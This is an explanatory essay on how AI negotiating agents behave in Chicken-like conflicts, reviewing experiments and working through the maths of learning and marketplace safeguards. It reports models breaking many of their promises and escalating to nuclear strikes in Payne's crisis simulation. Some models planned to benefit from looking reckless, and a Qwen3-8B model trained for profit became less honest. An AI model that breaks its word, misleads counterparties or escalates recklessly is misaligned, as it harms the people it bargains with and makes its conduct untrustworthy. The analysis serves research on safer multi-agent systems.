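A threat can be unreliable and still change what the other side does. In the Friday game, the seller's agent does better by yielding whenever it thinks the buyer's agent is more than 10% likely to hold. A buyer's agent that carries out only one threat in five is therefore still credible enough to win. A promise to yield has to be much more credible, because the seller's agent can safely hold only if it thinks the buyer's agent is more than 90% likely to keep that promise.

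A threat has to be more reliable when the crash is milder. In Snowdrift, yielding is the better reply only if the threat is true at least two-thirds of the time.

If both sides threaten to hold and both take the threat seriously, both yield and neither carries out its threat. This is roughly what the Llama agents did at the bar. They avoided the crash, but an opponent that realized the threats were empty could hold and win, as the Claude agent did. Once both sides realize this, they face the same game as they would without messages.

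If agents keep their word when it suits them, promises should be reliable in Weakest Link, where each player wants to match the others, and much less reliable in games like Chicken. Results from the repeated games mostly fit this prediction. In the last round, no model broke more than 11% of its promises in Weakest Link, while the rates in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol Bar ranged from 27% to 99%. But keeping promises didn't guarantee a good result. GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.64 out of a possible 5 in the last round of Weakest Link, while Claude agents got 5 in every round.

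The experiment with small models fits less well. Messages reduced switching by 45.8 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by 38.7 in Stag Hunt. They should have helped least in the Prisoner's Dilemma and most in Stag Hunt, where each agent wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Switching is an indirect measure of coordination, but this result and the effect of the unrelated sentences suggest that the messages worked partly by breaking a habit of alternating, and not only by telling each agent what the other would do.

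Neither of the two studies that count broken promises has a version without announcements, and in Snowdrift an agent scores only one point less by crashing than by yielding. A better test would have stronger models play Chicken with a disastrous penalty for crashing, with and without messages, and record whether they do what they say they will.

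## What do language models do when a threat can end in disaster?

A simulated nuclear crisis comes closer to such a test, because the models announce what they will do before they act, and the worst outcome is the destruction of both countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models threatened nuclear war in nearly every game and never made a concession. But the rules gave them little reason to concede. Two of the three models behaved very differently in another study, where clashing was the worst outcome for either side.

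### How the simulation worked

One country has more and better nuclear weapons, while the other has a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A game could last up to 40 turns, or between 12 and 20 if the scenario had a deadline.

On each turn, the two models simultaneously chose one option each from a list of 30. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they were before the crisis. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and nuclear threats to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 for scoring but gave the models only the descriptions.

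Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and publicly announced its own, which it didn't have to follow. The other side saw this signal only on the next turn, so it could build or damage the sender's reputation but couldn't affect the other side's move that turn.

The side with the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. If both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction.

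Payne also added accidents, which gave any move at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a move one to three steps higher. An accident is the reverse of a guardrail because it makes the outcome worse. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended.

### What the models did

In 95% of games, both sides went at least as far as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. The second figure includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack, so it may overstate how often the models launched nuclear weapons.

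No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option any of them chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Actions matched signals about 70% of the time overall, with rates of 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. This looks better than the promise-keeping in the ordinary games described earlier, but the measure is loose, because any action within 50 points of the signal counts as a match. A model that announced limited sanctions (20 points) and then started artillery exchanges and air strikes (60 points) would count as matching its signal. Claude's signals were also less reliable at higher levels of escalation. It matched 84% of them at low levels, but 70% of its actions in the middle range and 60% of its most extreme ones went further than it had announced.

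The biggest difference between games was whether the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points, just below a full-scale conventional assault, to 200, between moving nuclear weapons forward and testing one as a demonstration. The averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed.

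These are very few games, and if deadlines had no effect on GPT-5.2's chances, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced easier opponents in the deadline games. Five of those eight games were against Gemini, the weakest player, while three of the four without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest. But against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

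A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. In some, the models read that an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or planned to overthrow their government. In one, they read that there was a taboo on nuclear weapons, and then that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Running the same scenarios with and without deadlines would separate the two. Newer models would also be worth testing, since Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and all three companies have replaced the models used in the simulation.

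### How often threats worked

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model said what it would do if the other side took some step. The other side chose a milder action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and stayed at the same level or escalated after the rest.

Payne's count shows that most threats failed, but not that they provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, as he concludes, because it groups models that stayed at the same level with those that escalated. It also lacks a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. Threats helped a little if models chose a milder action 20% of the time without one, but backfired if they did so 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the total mostly describes how others reacted to a model that often acted less aggressively than it talked.

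Nuclear moves were no more effective. The other side chose a milder action after 25% of them. For actions at the level of a limited nuclear strike or above, Payne gives this rate as 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28) in another.

Even a doubtful threat can work in the Friday game, because yielding avoids a crash. But in Payne's simulation, a side that yielded to a threat widened the gap between the two sides' actions and so lost more territory. Some threats could also gain territory without persuading the opponent. Threatening to destroy the enemy's cities was one of the highest-scoring actions, and once either side had used a nuclear weapon, the threat gained territory at its full value. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 when GPT-5.2 made this threat and won outright.

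Payne also argues that models escalated faster when they believed each other's threats. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns with neither side going beyond the first nuclear warnings. It's hard to conclude anything about credibility in general from one game of each kind.

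### Deliberate war and accidental war

All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below an all-out attack. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets. Claude never launched an all-out attack, though it often went as far as threatening the enemy's cities.

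Every game had a winner, so the attacks were one-sided and the worst outcome, in which both sides launch everything at once, never occurred.

Gemini chose to attack on turn 4 of a scenario that came close to recommending it. The text said that the enemy might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitating meant annihilation. But an attack wasn't inevitable. In a game with the same scenario, Claude pointed out significant gaps in its intelligence about the enemy, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

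The line between deliberate and accidental war is not always clear. A final nuclear warning is one step below an all-out attack, so any accident after the warning leads to all-out war. A model that chooses the warning therefore runs a 5% to 15% risk of the worst action on the list, even if it intends to go no further. Tactical strikes are safer in this respect, because only the largest possible jump could turn them into an all-out attack.

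Both accidents also ended the game in GPT-5.2's favour, so two of its six wins with a deadline came on turns when an accident had made its move more extreme. It isn't clear whether the moves it chose would have been enough to win.

At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told the other side that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, and some models planned to benefit from looking reckless. Admitting an accident might have calmed a crisis, but an attacker could make the same claim after a deliberate strike, so the other side would have had little reason to believe it.

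### Did the models have a reason to yield?

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the simulation never rewarded concessions. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so no deal could leave both better off. Deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios also included warnings against giving in. In one, the models read that backing down would drive their allies to the other side.

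Payne compares the simulation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits better than Chicken because a more aggressive action generally brings a better territorial result whatever the other side does. The exception is when both sides launch everything, but that gives a model little reason for restraint if it predicts that its opponent will stop short of doing so.

A deadline makes restraint even less attractive to the side that is behind. In one scenario, two countries compete for mineral rights, and the one with more territory after 15 turns gets everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Similarly, if yielding on Friday also cost a company $9,000, its agent would have nothing to lose by holding out.

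The scoring doesn't explain everything, though. Proposing a ceasefire would have lost the models hardly any more territory than returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. A game could last up to 40 turns, so there was time to find out whether the other side would respond. The models may have missed an option that risked little, although the rules didn't reward the peace it might have brought.

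### The same models when both sides can lose

If Payne's models escalated because it benefited them, they should yield when a clash would be the worst outcome for both sides. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GT-HARMBENCH* with 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 short stories about risks from a database compiled at MIT, each structured as one of six simple games. In the 379 Chicken stories, players choose between a safe action (yielding) and an aggressive one (holding).

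The model reads the story from each side in turn and chooses an action without knowing what the other side will do. The stories describe the consequences in words, without numbers. Cobben and colleagues count a result as socially beneficial if it gives the two sides the highest possible total payoff. The models reached such a result in 61% of all stories. The table shows how often they did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken.

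| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 91% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 75% | 90% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 54% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 27% | 36% |
| **Average of all 15 models** | 47% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the only model that deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's simulation, did as well as GPT-5.2 in Chicken but very badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek's results differ even more between the two games. These models evidently respond to whether a clash is the worst outcome, which suggests that Payne's models mostly lacked a reason to yield rather than the ability to recognize one. The low scores of Grok and Qwen show that not every model responds this way. The comparison with Payne's simulation is also imperfect because each story involves a single decision, with no deadline and no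 earlier moves to react to.

The Chicken scores don't show exactly how often both sides yielded. In about a third of the Chicken stories, including the Friday game, the total payoff is the same whether both sides yield or only one does, so both outcomes count as beneficial.

A model that yields so reliably is also easy to exploit, because a rival that expects it to yield can safely hold firm. The scores in the table come from models playing against themselves. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score over all the games fell by six points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

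When the researchers added the payoffs to the stories as numbers, beneficial results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by between 15 and 30 points for Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models. The choices and consequences were the same, so the numbers themselves seem to have made the models more self-interested. The models in Payne's study saw figures for territory and military strength on every turn, which may have had a similar effect.

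### When a promise to yield causes a crash

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding a few sentences to each story. They tested five kinds of addition on six models. In one, the other side promises to do what is best for both. In another, it has signed a binding contract to do so. The other three involve advice from a trusted mediator, penalties, and payments from the other side.

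All five additions improved the average over the six games, and the mediator helped most, raising it by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, promises and contracts made things worse. Both sides were aggressive in 6% of cases without any addition, in 26% when the models read that the other side had promised to yield, and in 38% when they read that it had signed a contract to yield.

Both models read a message saying that the other side had to yield, and neither was told that it had to yield itself, so both held. Each had a good reason to hold, since holding gives the best outcome against a side that is sure to yield.

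Real contracts would prevent this if they were enforced, because both sides would have to yield. The result for promises is more worrying, because real agents can promise to yield and then hold. A promise meant to calm the other side can encourage it to hold, and if both sides make and believe such promises, they both hold and crash.

The mediator told each side to take the action that was best for both, so the improvement partly reflects how readily models follow advice. A mediator may help less when a company that wants the whole $2,000 has told its agent to ignore such advice.

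### Nuclear advice without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a country should do in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, written by experts in international relations. The models had no opponent and received no score, and the scenarios had no right answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear.

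The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also most often recommended not escalating at all, in 58%.

These rates are per choice, so they can't be compared directly with Payne's finding of nuclear use in 95% of games. Payne's games contained about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If a model chose a nuclear strike 1.9% of the time, independently on each occasion, about 45% of games that long would include at least one. In Payne's simulation, about 5% of choices before the final turn were at the level of a limited nuclear strike or above. That is still higher than in the benchmark, but by much less than the 95% figure suggests.

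Like Payne, Jensen and colleagues found that models differ and that the description of a crisis can change what they do. When sentences were added to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Payne's deadline scenarios similarly changed GPT-5.2's behavior but had little effect on Claude and Gemini. Seven of the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also mention Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

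The same model often gives different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Models were more consistent with only two options, as in the stories of Cobben and colleagues, where they gave their most common answer in 92% of repeated runs. Payne's models had 30 options on every turn, and each choice affected later turns, so repeating the 21 games could easily produce a different winner.

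## How does learning change who gives way?

The models in Payne's simulation didn't learn from one game to the next. An agent that does learn brings habits from earlier negotiations into later ones. In Chicken, an agent learns to hold if its opponents keep yielding, and to yield if they keep holding. Pedestrians might learn to hold in the same way once they find that automated cars stop for them. When the same two agents meet repeatedly, a small early difference can settle which one gives way from then on.

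### A few rounds of learning

A simple learning rule is enough to produce this. Each agent in the Friday game keeps two numbers, its estimates of what holding and yielding bring. It plays the move with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if the two are equal, but in one round out of 20 it tries the other move. After each round, it corrects its estimate for the move it has just played:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff − old estimate).

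The other estimate doesn't change. Both agents start with an estimate of 0.9 for each move, which is the expected payoff of either move in the mixed equilibrium. In round 1, the coin tosses make the buyer's agent hold and the seller's agent yield. The table shows the estimates after each round.

| Round | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's estimates (hold, yield) | Seller's estimates (hold, yield) |
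|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | holds | yields | 1.01, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| **2** | holds | holds | 0.01, 0.90 | −0.09, 0.81 |
| **3** | yields | yields | 0.01, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.83 |
| **4** | holds (a try) | yields | 0.21, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.75 |

In round 1, yielding earns the seller's agent less than it estimated, so it holds in round 2 and the agents crash. The crash lowers both agents' estimates for holding, so in round 3 they both yield and split the gain equally. But whenever one agent tries holding while the other yields, the one that holds gets 2 and its estimate for holding rises. After seven successful tries, the buyer's agent rates holding above yielding and holds every time. The seller's agent now gets nothing, so its estimate for yielding falls towards 0, but it keeps yielding because it expects −0.09 from holding. If the seller's agent had made its successful tries first, the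 roles would be reversed.

These roles usually survive a challenge. If the seller's agent later tries holding, the buyer's agent lowers its estimate for holding from almost 2 to about 0.9 after the crash and goes back to yielding. But the buyer's agent needs only one more successful try at holding to resume its old role, while the seller's agent would need 11 to take over that role.

More sophisticated learners also settle into a pattern where one agent holds and the other yields. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), when two agents learned without accounting for each other's learning, one came to always hold and the other to always yield. Small differences in their starting parameters determined which agent yielded. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes pairs of agents that had to cross each other's path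 without colliding. One learned to go straight to its target and the other to wait or step aside. Their positions were symmetrical, and the roles depended on which agent happened to find the reward first.

Lasting roles are not inevitable. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) predicts that in some games between two large groups, both groups will settle on the same mixture of holding and yielding if each player sees only what its own opponent does. This is most likely when the extra gain from winning about equals the loss from a crash, both measured against an equal split. In the Friday game, the extra gain is $1,000 and the loss is $10,000, so the prediction may not apply.

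### Why crashes are poor teachers

An agent in the Friday game should stop holding if its opponents hold more than 10% of the time. If they hold one time in eight, holding earns $625 on average and yielding earns $875. But an agent that holds ten times in a row against such opponents has a 26% chance of never crashing. In that case it will have made $20,000, and its own results will favor continuing to hold.

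Learning is even slower when crashes are rarer and worse. If a crash cost $99,000, an agent should yield to opponents that hold more than 1% of the time. Against opponents that hold 2% of the time, an agent that always held would win 49 times on average before its first crash.

When crashes are common, the agent learns sooner, but each crash costs it $9,000. It can also overreact to one crash. Against opponents that hold only 5% of the time, it should keep holding, but under the simple rule a single crash is enough to make it yield.

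An agent can learn how often its opponents hold without ever crashing, because when it yields, it can tell from its payoff what the other side did. The simple rule wastes this information because it corrects only the estimate for the move the agent played, but an agent that knows the payoff table can work out what holding would have brought. Developers can also let agents crash in simulations, where a crash does no real damage, but what the agents learn depends on how closely the simulated opponents resemble real ones.

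### Taking advantage of a learner

An agent that knows how its opponent learns can influence what the opponent learns. If the buyer's agent holds in every round against a seller's agent that follows the simple rule, they crash once in the first two rounds. After that, the seller's agent yields except when it tries the other move, so the buyer averages $1,450 a round. Compared with an equal split in every round, the buyer recovers its loss from the first crash in about 22 rounds.

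In *opponent shaping*, an agent anticipates and influences how its opponents learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes work on such agents by Foerster and colleagues in 2018, and a later method by Lu and colleagues that doesn't need an explicit model of the opponent. According to *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, such a learner can steer its opponent in Chicken towards the outcome it prefers, and one promising way is to move towards not swerving, whatever the opponent does. A learner that does this arrives at Schelling's commitment without anyone having programmed it to commit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the research to language models, including training in repeated Chicken against opponents with different initial tendencies to swerve.

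Holding unconditionally works only on an opponent that adapts. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, used simulations without human participants to study what happens when neither side holds unconditionally. They paired reward-maximising learners, which represent AIs, with agents based on prospect theory, which represent humans. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel a loss more than twice as strongly as an equal gain, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

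Their version of Chicken is the Friday game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. This makes no difference to a reward-maximiser, but it may matter to a loss-averse agent, because yielding to a holder now means losing 1 instead of breaking even.

Some of the simulated humans, called "aware", knew the payoffs and never learned. An aware human works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then picks the move with the better outcome. Since the best reply to holding is to yield, it always holds, and learners gave way to it. Two aware humans crashed repeatedly, because each chose as if the other would see its move and respond. A reward-maximiser that reasoned the same way would also hold, so loss aversion doesn't explain this behaviour.

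The other simulated humans learned from their results, and the AI had no clear advantage over them. When neither side remembered earlier rounds, most pairs settled into a pattern where one side held course and the other swerved. When both remembered the last two rounds, learners often mixed the two moves, swerving about 60% or 80% of the time. It's hard to tell how the learning humans did without memory, because Waldner and colleagues first report that these humans beat the AI under two of three ways of setting the reference point, but later write that the humans struggled. Each simulated AI is just a table of estimates, which is much simpler than a language model.

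### Learning to make binding deals

Agents can also learn to avoid a clash by agreeing on their moves in advance. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds two stages before each move. Each agent first proposes an action for itself, then sees the combined plan and decides whether to commit to it. The plan is binding if every agent commits; otherwise, each agent chooses its own move.

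Each agent therefore has to learn what to propose, when to commit and how to play if there is no deal. Ordinary learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues developed a method that lets an agent calculate how a small change in its proposal would change the other agents' chances of committing, and how this would affect its own reward. The agent then adjusts its proposals to increase that reward. In one version, it has access to the other agents' decision rules during training, while in the other it estimates those rules from the agents' behaviour. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal.

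Zhu and colleagues tested the method in several games.

- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it, though they still defected whenever there was no deal. Agents that learned independently always ended up defecting, and so did agents that could promise each other payments. A mediator that aimed for the highest total reward came second.
- In a game on a row of four squares, each agent gained by advancing towards the other's starting point, but both did better if they stayed back. Only agents using the new method learned to stay back.
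- In a third game, an agent that plays the aggressive move alone gains 2 and the other loses 1, while matching moves bring nothing. No plan for a single round benefits both sides. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which brings each an average of 0.5 a round.
- In a public goods game with two to ten agents, they accepted the combined plan more than 99% of the time.

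Zhu and colleagues didn't test the method on Chicken, but in the Friday game it should work well between agents that would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium. Each expects $900 without a deal and $1,000 if both commit to yielding, so both should accept. But if the buyer's agent has already learned to hold and the seller's agent to yield, the buyer gets $2,000 without a deal and has no reason to accept an equal split. So agents that expect to negotiate this way still have a reason to compete to become the holder. The method also needs something to enforce the deals, and in these experiments the game did that.

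### Training language models for profit

Language-model agents can change their behaviour within a conversation, as some did when they broke fewer promises in later rounds, but training changes the model itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain over the same kind of goods as in their other experiments. Its reward was its share of the available gain, or zero if it made no deal.

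They first trained it in one role against an untrained opponent, using two methods. Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gain. Training the seller raised it by 35% with one method and 47% with the other. The trained agents were also rated less honest, although they had not been rewarded for misleading anyone. On GPT-5.2's ratings, again from 0 to 4, the buyer's score fell by about 0.35 points and the seller's by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the method.

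The tougher of the two sellers raised its average price slightly above the most the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers who made a deal lost money on average. But its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the milder seller. As a result, its average share rose by only 18 points, while the milder seller's rose by 31.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to play both roles against itself. The trained model pushed much harder as a seller than as a buyer. In these games, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and the agents closed fewer deals than untrained ones. It isn't clear why sellers benefited. The trained agents made extreme offers, though their messages stayed bland. In one example, a buyer could pay at most $6.17 for a bag of salt. The untrained agents agreed on $5.84 in the first round, whereas the trained seller opened at $7.00 and the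 two settled at $6.50.

This training reduced the two sides' total gain. The paper's main text reports a loss of up to 14% of the available gain when the trained model played both sides. But its appendix reports the 14% loss for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and a loss of 8% when the trained model played both sides.

### When the opponents change

An agent's training prepares it for the opponents it trained with. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests for trained agents, pairs them with unfamiliar partners in a version of Chicken. Some partners mostly hold firm, others mostly yield, some reciprocate, and one yields for a while and then starts holding firm. To do well, an agent has to recognise what kind of partner it has and respond if that partner's behaviour changes.

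An agent that can't do this may lose a lot of money. If 2% of opponents hold during training, an agent in the Friday game learns to hold and makes $1,780 on average. If it then meets opponents that hold 20% of the time, it loses $200 on average, when it could have made $800 by yielding. The opposite mistake costs about as much but never causes a crash. An agent that learned to yield because its opponents often held makes $980 on average against opponents that hold 2% of the time, when it could have made $1,780 by holding.

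The danger is greatest when both agents learned among opponents that yield, because both then hold and they crash. This can happen even if each developer's agents never crash with one another. For example, one developer's agents may have learned that the seller holds and the buyer yields, and another's that the buyer holds and the seller yields. When the first developer's seller meets the second developer's buyer, both hold and they crash.

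The cost of failure can also differ between training and deployment. The tougher seller in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment learned in a setting where a failed deal cost it nothing. If it behaved the same way in the Friday negotiation, the better prices would bring its company about $370 more on average, but the extra failures would cost the company about $2,500.

Developers can reduce these risks by training agents against many kinds of opponents and with realistic penalties for failure. They can also let agents keep learning after deployment, but a stubborn opponent can then teach those agents to yield.

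## What happens to the game when a safeguard prevents the crash?

Another way to limit the damage is to change what happens when agents clash, rather than train them to bargain differently. Suppose the buyer and the seller on Friday negotiate through an online marketplace that imposes some kind of deal if both agents still hold at the deadline. The parts then arrive and the production line keeps running. This guardrail covers both companies, and both agents know about it before they start.

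In the mixed equilibrium, each agent holds one time in ten and each company expects $900. A guardrail that cut each company's loss from a crash from $9,000 to $1,000 would raise this to $980 if the agents still held one time in ten. But they hold this rarely only because a crash is so bad, and with a smaller loss they would hold more often.

### The point at which yielding stops making sense

If an agent expects the other to hold, it can yield and get nothing, or hold and get the fallback outcome that the safeguard puts in place of the crash. It has a reason to yield only if the fallback is worse for it than getting nothing. If the fallback is better, holding is the dominant strategy, because holding is also better than yielding when the other agent yields.

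An agent still has a reason to yield if the guardrail's fallback leaves its company worse off than yielding would, however much harm the guardrail prevents. A fallback that costs each company $100 prevents nearly all the damage but preserves that reason, whereas a fallback that earns each company $100 removes it.

The next four calculations apply the usual definitions of dominance and equilibrium to the Friday payoffs, changing only what happens when both agents hold. They don't come from published studies.

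### A softer crash

Suppose the marketplace can find emergency replacements at a high price, so that each company loses $1,000 instead of $9,000 when both agents hold. Each agent then holds 50% of the time instead of 10%, by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + *c*). The agents crash in 25% of negotiations instead of 1%, and each company's expected payoff falls from $900 to $500.

Each crash does a ninth of the damage but happens 25 times as often, so the average damage to each company rises from $90 to $250 per negotiation. The companies also lose the gains from deals they fail to make. The table shows what happens as the fallback improves further.

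| Fallback for each company | Each agent holds | Both hold | Each company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−$9,000** | 10% | 1% | $900 |
| **−$4,000** | 20% | 4% | $800 |
| **−$1,000** | 50% | 25% | $500 |
| **−$250** | 80% | 64% | $200 |
| **$0** | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| **$500** | 100% | 100% | $500 |
| **$900** | 100% | 100% | $900 |

Improving the fallback makes both companies poorer until the fallback is worth as much as yielding. Each further improvement makes them richer, but they don't get back to $900 until the fallback is worth $900.

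By making a crash less costly, the safeguard also encourages agents to commit. The first agent to lock itself into holding still wins, because the other would rather get nothing than lose $1,000. When both agents can try to commit and either attempt can fail, trying is dominant without the safeguard only if attempts succeed less than about 11% of the time. With the safeguard, trying is dominant at success rates up to 60%. If half of all attempts succeed, both agents try, they crash 31% of the time, and each company earns $375 on average. Without the safeguard, they would crash about 2% of the time and each company would earn about $800 on average.

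### A fallback that beats yielding

Suppose the marketplace imposes an equal split and charges each company a fee. Each company then gets *g*, an amount between 0 and 1 in units of $1,000. With a $400 fee, *g* is 0.6. Holding is dominant, so both agents hold and each company gets $600. Each would have got $1,000 if both had yielded, so the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This guardrail raises the companies' average payoff above that of the mixed equilibrium only if the fee is below $100. But even with the $400 fee, neither company can lose $9,000, and an owner who couldn't survive such a loss may happily accept $600 for certain. The guardrail also helps a company whose agent would otherwise always yield, at the expense of the company that used to win.

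The guardrail also makes conditional programs much safer. If the buyer submits *split* and the seller submits *seller first*, each company loses $9,000 without a guardrail but gets $600 with this one. *Seller first* is also no longer stable, because a buyer facing it can get $600 rather than nothing by always holding. Each side can secure $600 this way, so every stable pair of programs must give each company between $600 and $1,400 on average. The companies still have to choose between programs, but the range of stable payoffs is narrower.

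### A coin toss at the deadline

If both agents hold, the marketplace could instead toss a fair coin to decide which must yield. One company then gets $2,000 and the other nothing, an average of $1,000 each. Each agent does better by holding whatever the other does. If the other yields, holding brings $2,000 instead of $1,000, and if the other holds, it brings an average of $1,000 instead of nothing. Both agents therefore always hold, and the marketplace tosses the coin every time. On average, each company does as well as if both agents had yielded.

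The coin toss removes the reason to race to commit, because committing first gains nothing. If the buyer's agent locks itself into holding, the seller's agent also holds and waits for the toss. A threat or a reputation for stubbornness is equally useless, because each works by making the other side yield.

An owner who dislikes risk would rather have $1,000 for certain than gamble on $2,000. For such owners the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a mild one. The marketplace could avoid the gamble by imposing an equal split without a fee, but it would need to know which price splits the gain equally.

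Bargaining theory usually gives better odds to the company that has less to lose from a missed deal. This may also seem fairer, but Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, show why it fails when only the company itself knows how much it would lose. In their example, two people must decide which of them gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. If both know each other's attitude to risk, standard theories give better odds to the more cautious person, who finds a certain 25 cents more attractive. If these attitudes are private but both people are sure to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, a rule that treats them alike and never wastes the dollar has to give them equal odds. On Friday, a marketplace that favoured companies with spare parts in the warehouse would give every company a reason to claim that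 it had some.

### A safeguard that sometimes fails

Suppose the coin-toss system breaks down with probability *q*, and a breakdown costs each company the full $9,000. When both agents hold, each can expect

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−9) = 1 − 10*q*.

This is better than yielding if *q* is below 0.1. Holding is then dominant, so both agents always hold. Every breakdown therefore leads to a crash, and the crash rate is *q*.

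If *q* is above 0.1, the game is Chicken again, with an average loss of 10*q* − 1 when both hold. Putting this loss into the formula for the mixed equilibrium gives *p* = 1/(10*q*). A crash requires both agents to hold and the system to break down, so the crash rate is

*q* × *p*² = 1/(100*q*).

| How often the guardrail fails | Each agent holds | Crash rate | Each company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
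| **Always (no guardrail)** | 10% | 1% | $900 |
| **50%** | 20% | 2% | $800 |
| **20%** | 50% | 5% | $500 |
| **10%** | 100% | 10% | $0 |
| **5%** | 100% | 5% | $500 |
| **1%** | 100% | 1% | $900 |
| **0.1%** | 100% | 0.1% | $990 |

A guardrail that works nine times out of ten is the worst possible one. It makes crashes ten times as common as they would be with no guardrail and eliminates the companies' expected gain. A guardrail is better than none only if it fails less than once in 100 times.

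A developer needs a lot of testing to establish this. A guardrail that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row.

The agents' knowledge of the guardrail causes the trouble. If the agents had never heard of a guardrail that fails 5% of the time, they would both hold once in 100 negotiations and crash once in 2,000. Because they know about it, they crash once in 20. (Some proposals would therefore have agents bargain as if the crash were still costly.)

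### What if agents don't randomise?

The result for the softer crash assumes that agents play the mixed equilibrium, which real agents may not do. If two agents have settled into roles, with one holding and the other yielding, a softer crash changes nothing as long as it remains worse than yielding. An agent that always yields out of habit may not respond to the change either. Most of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested on Chicken stories came quite close to always yielding.

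However, the softer crash can leave the companies worse off even if the agents don't reach the equilibrium exactly. If each agent used to hold 10% of the time, this happens once each holds more than about 22% of the time.

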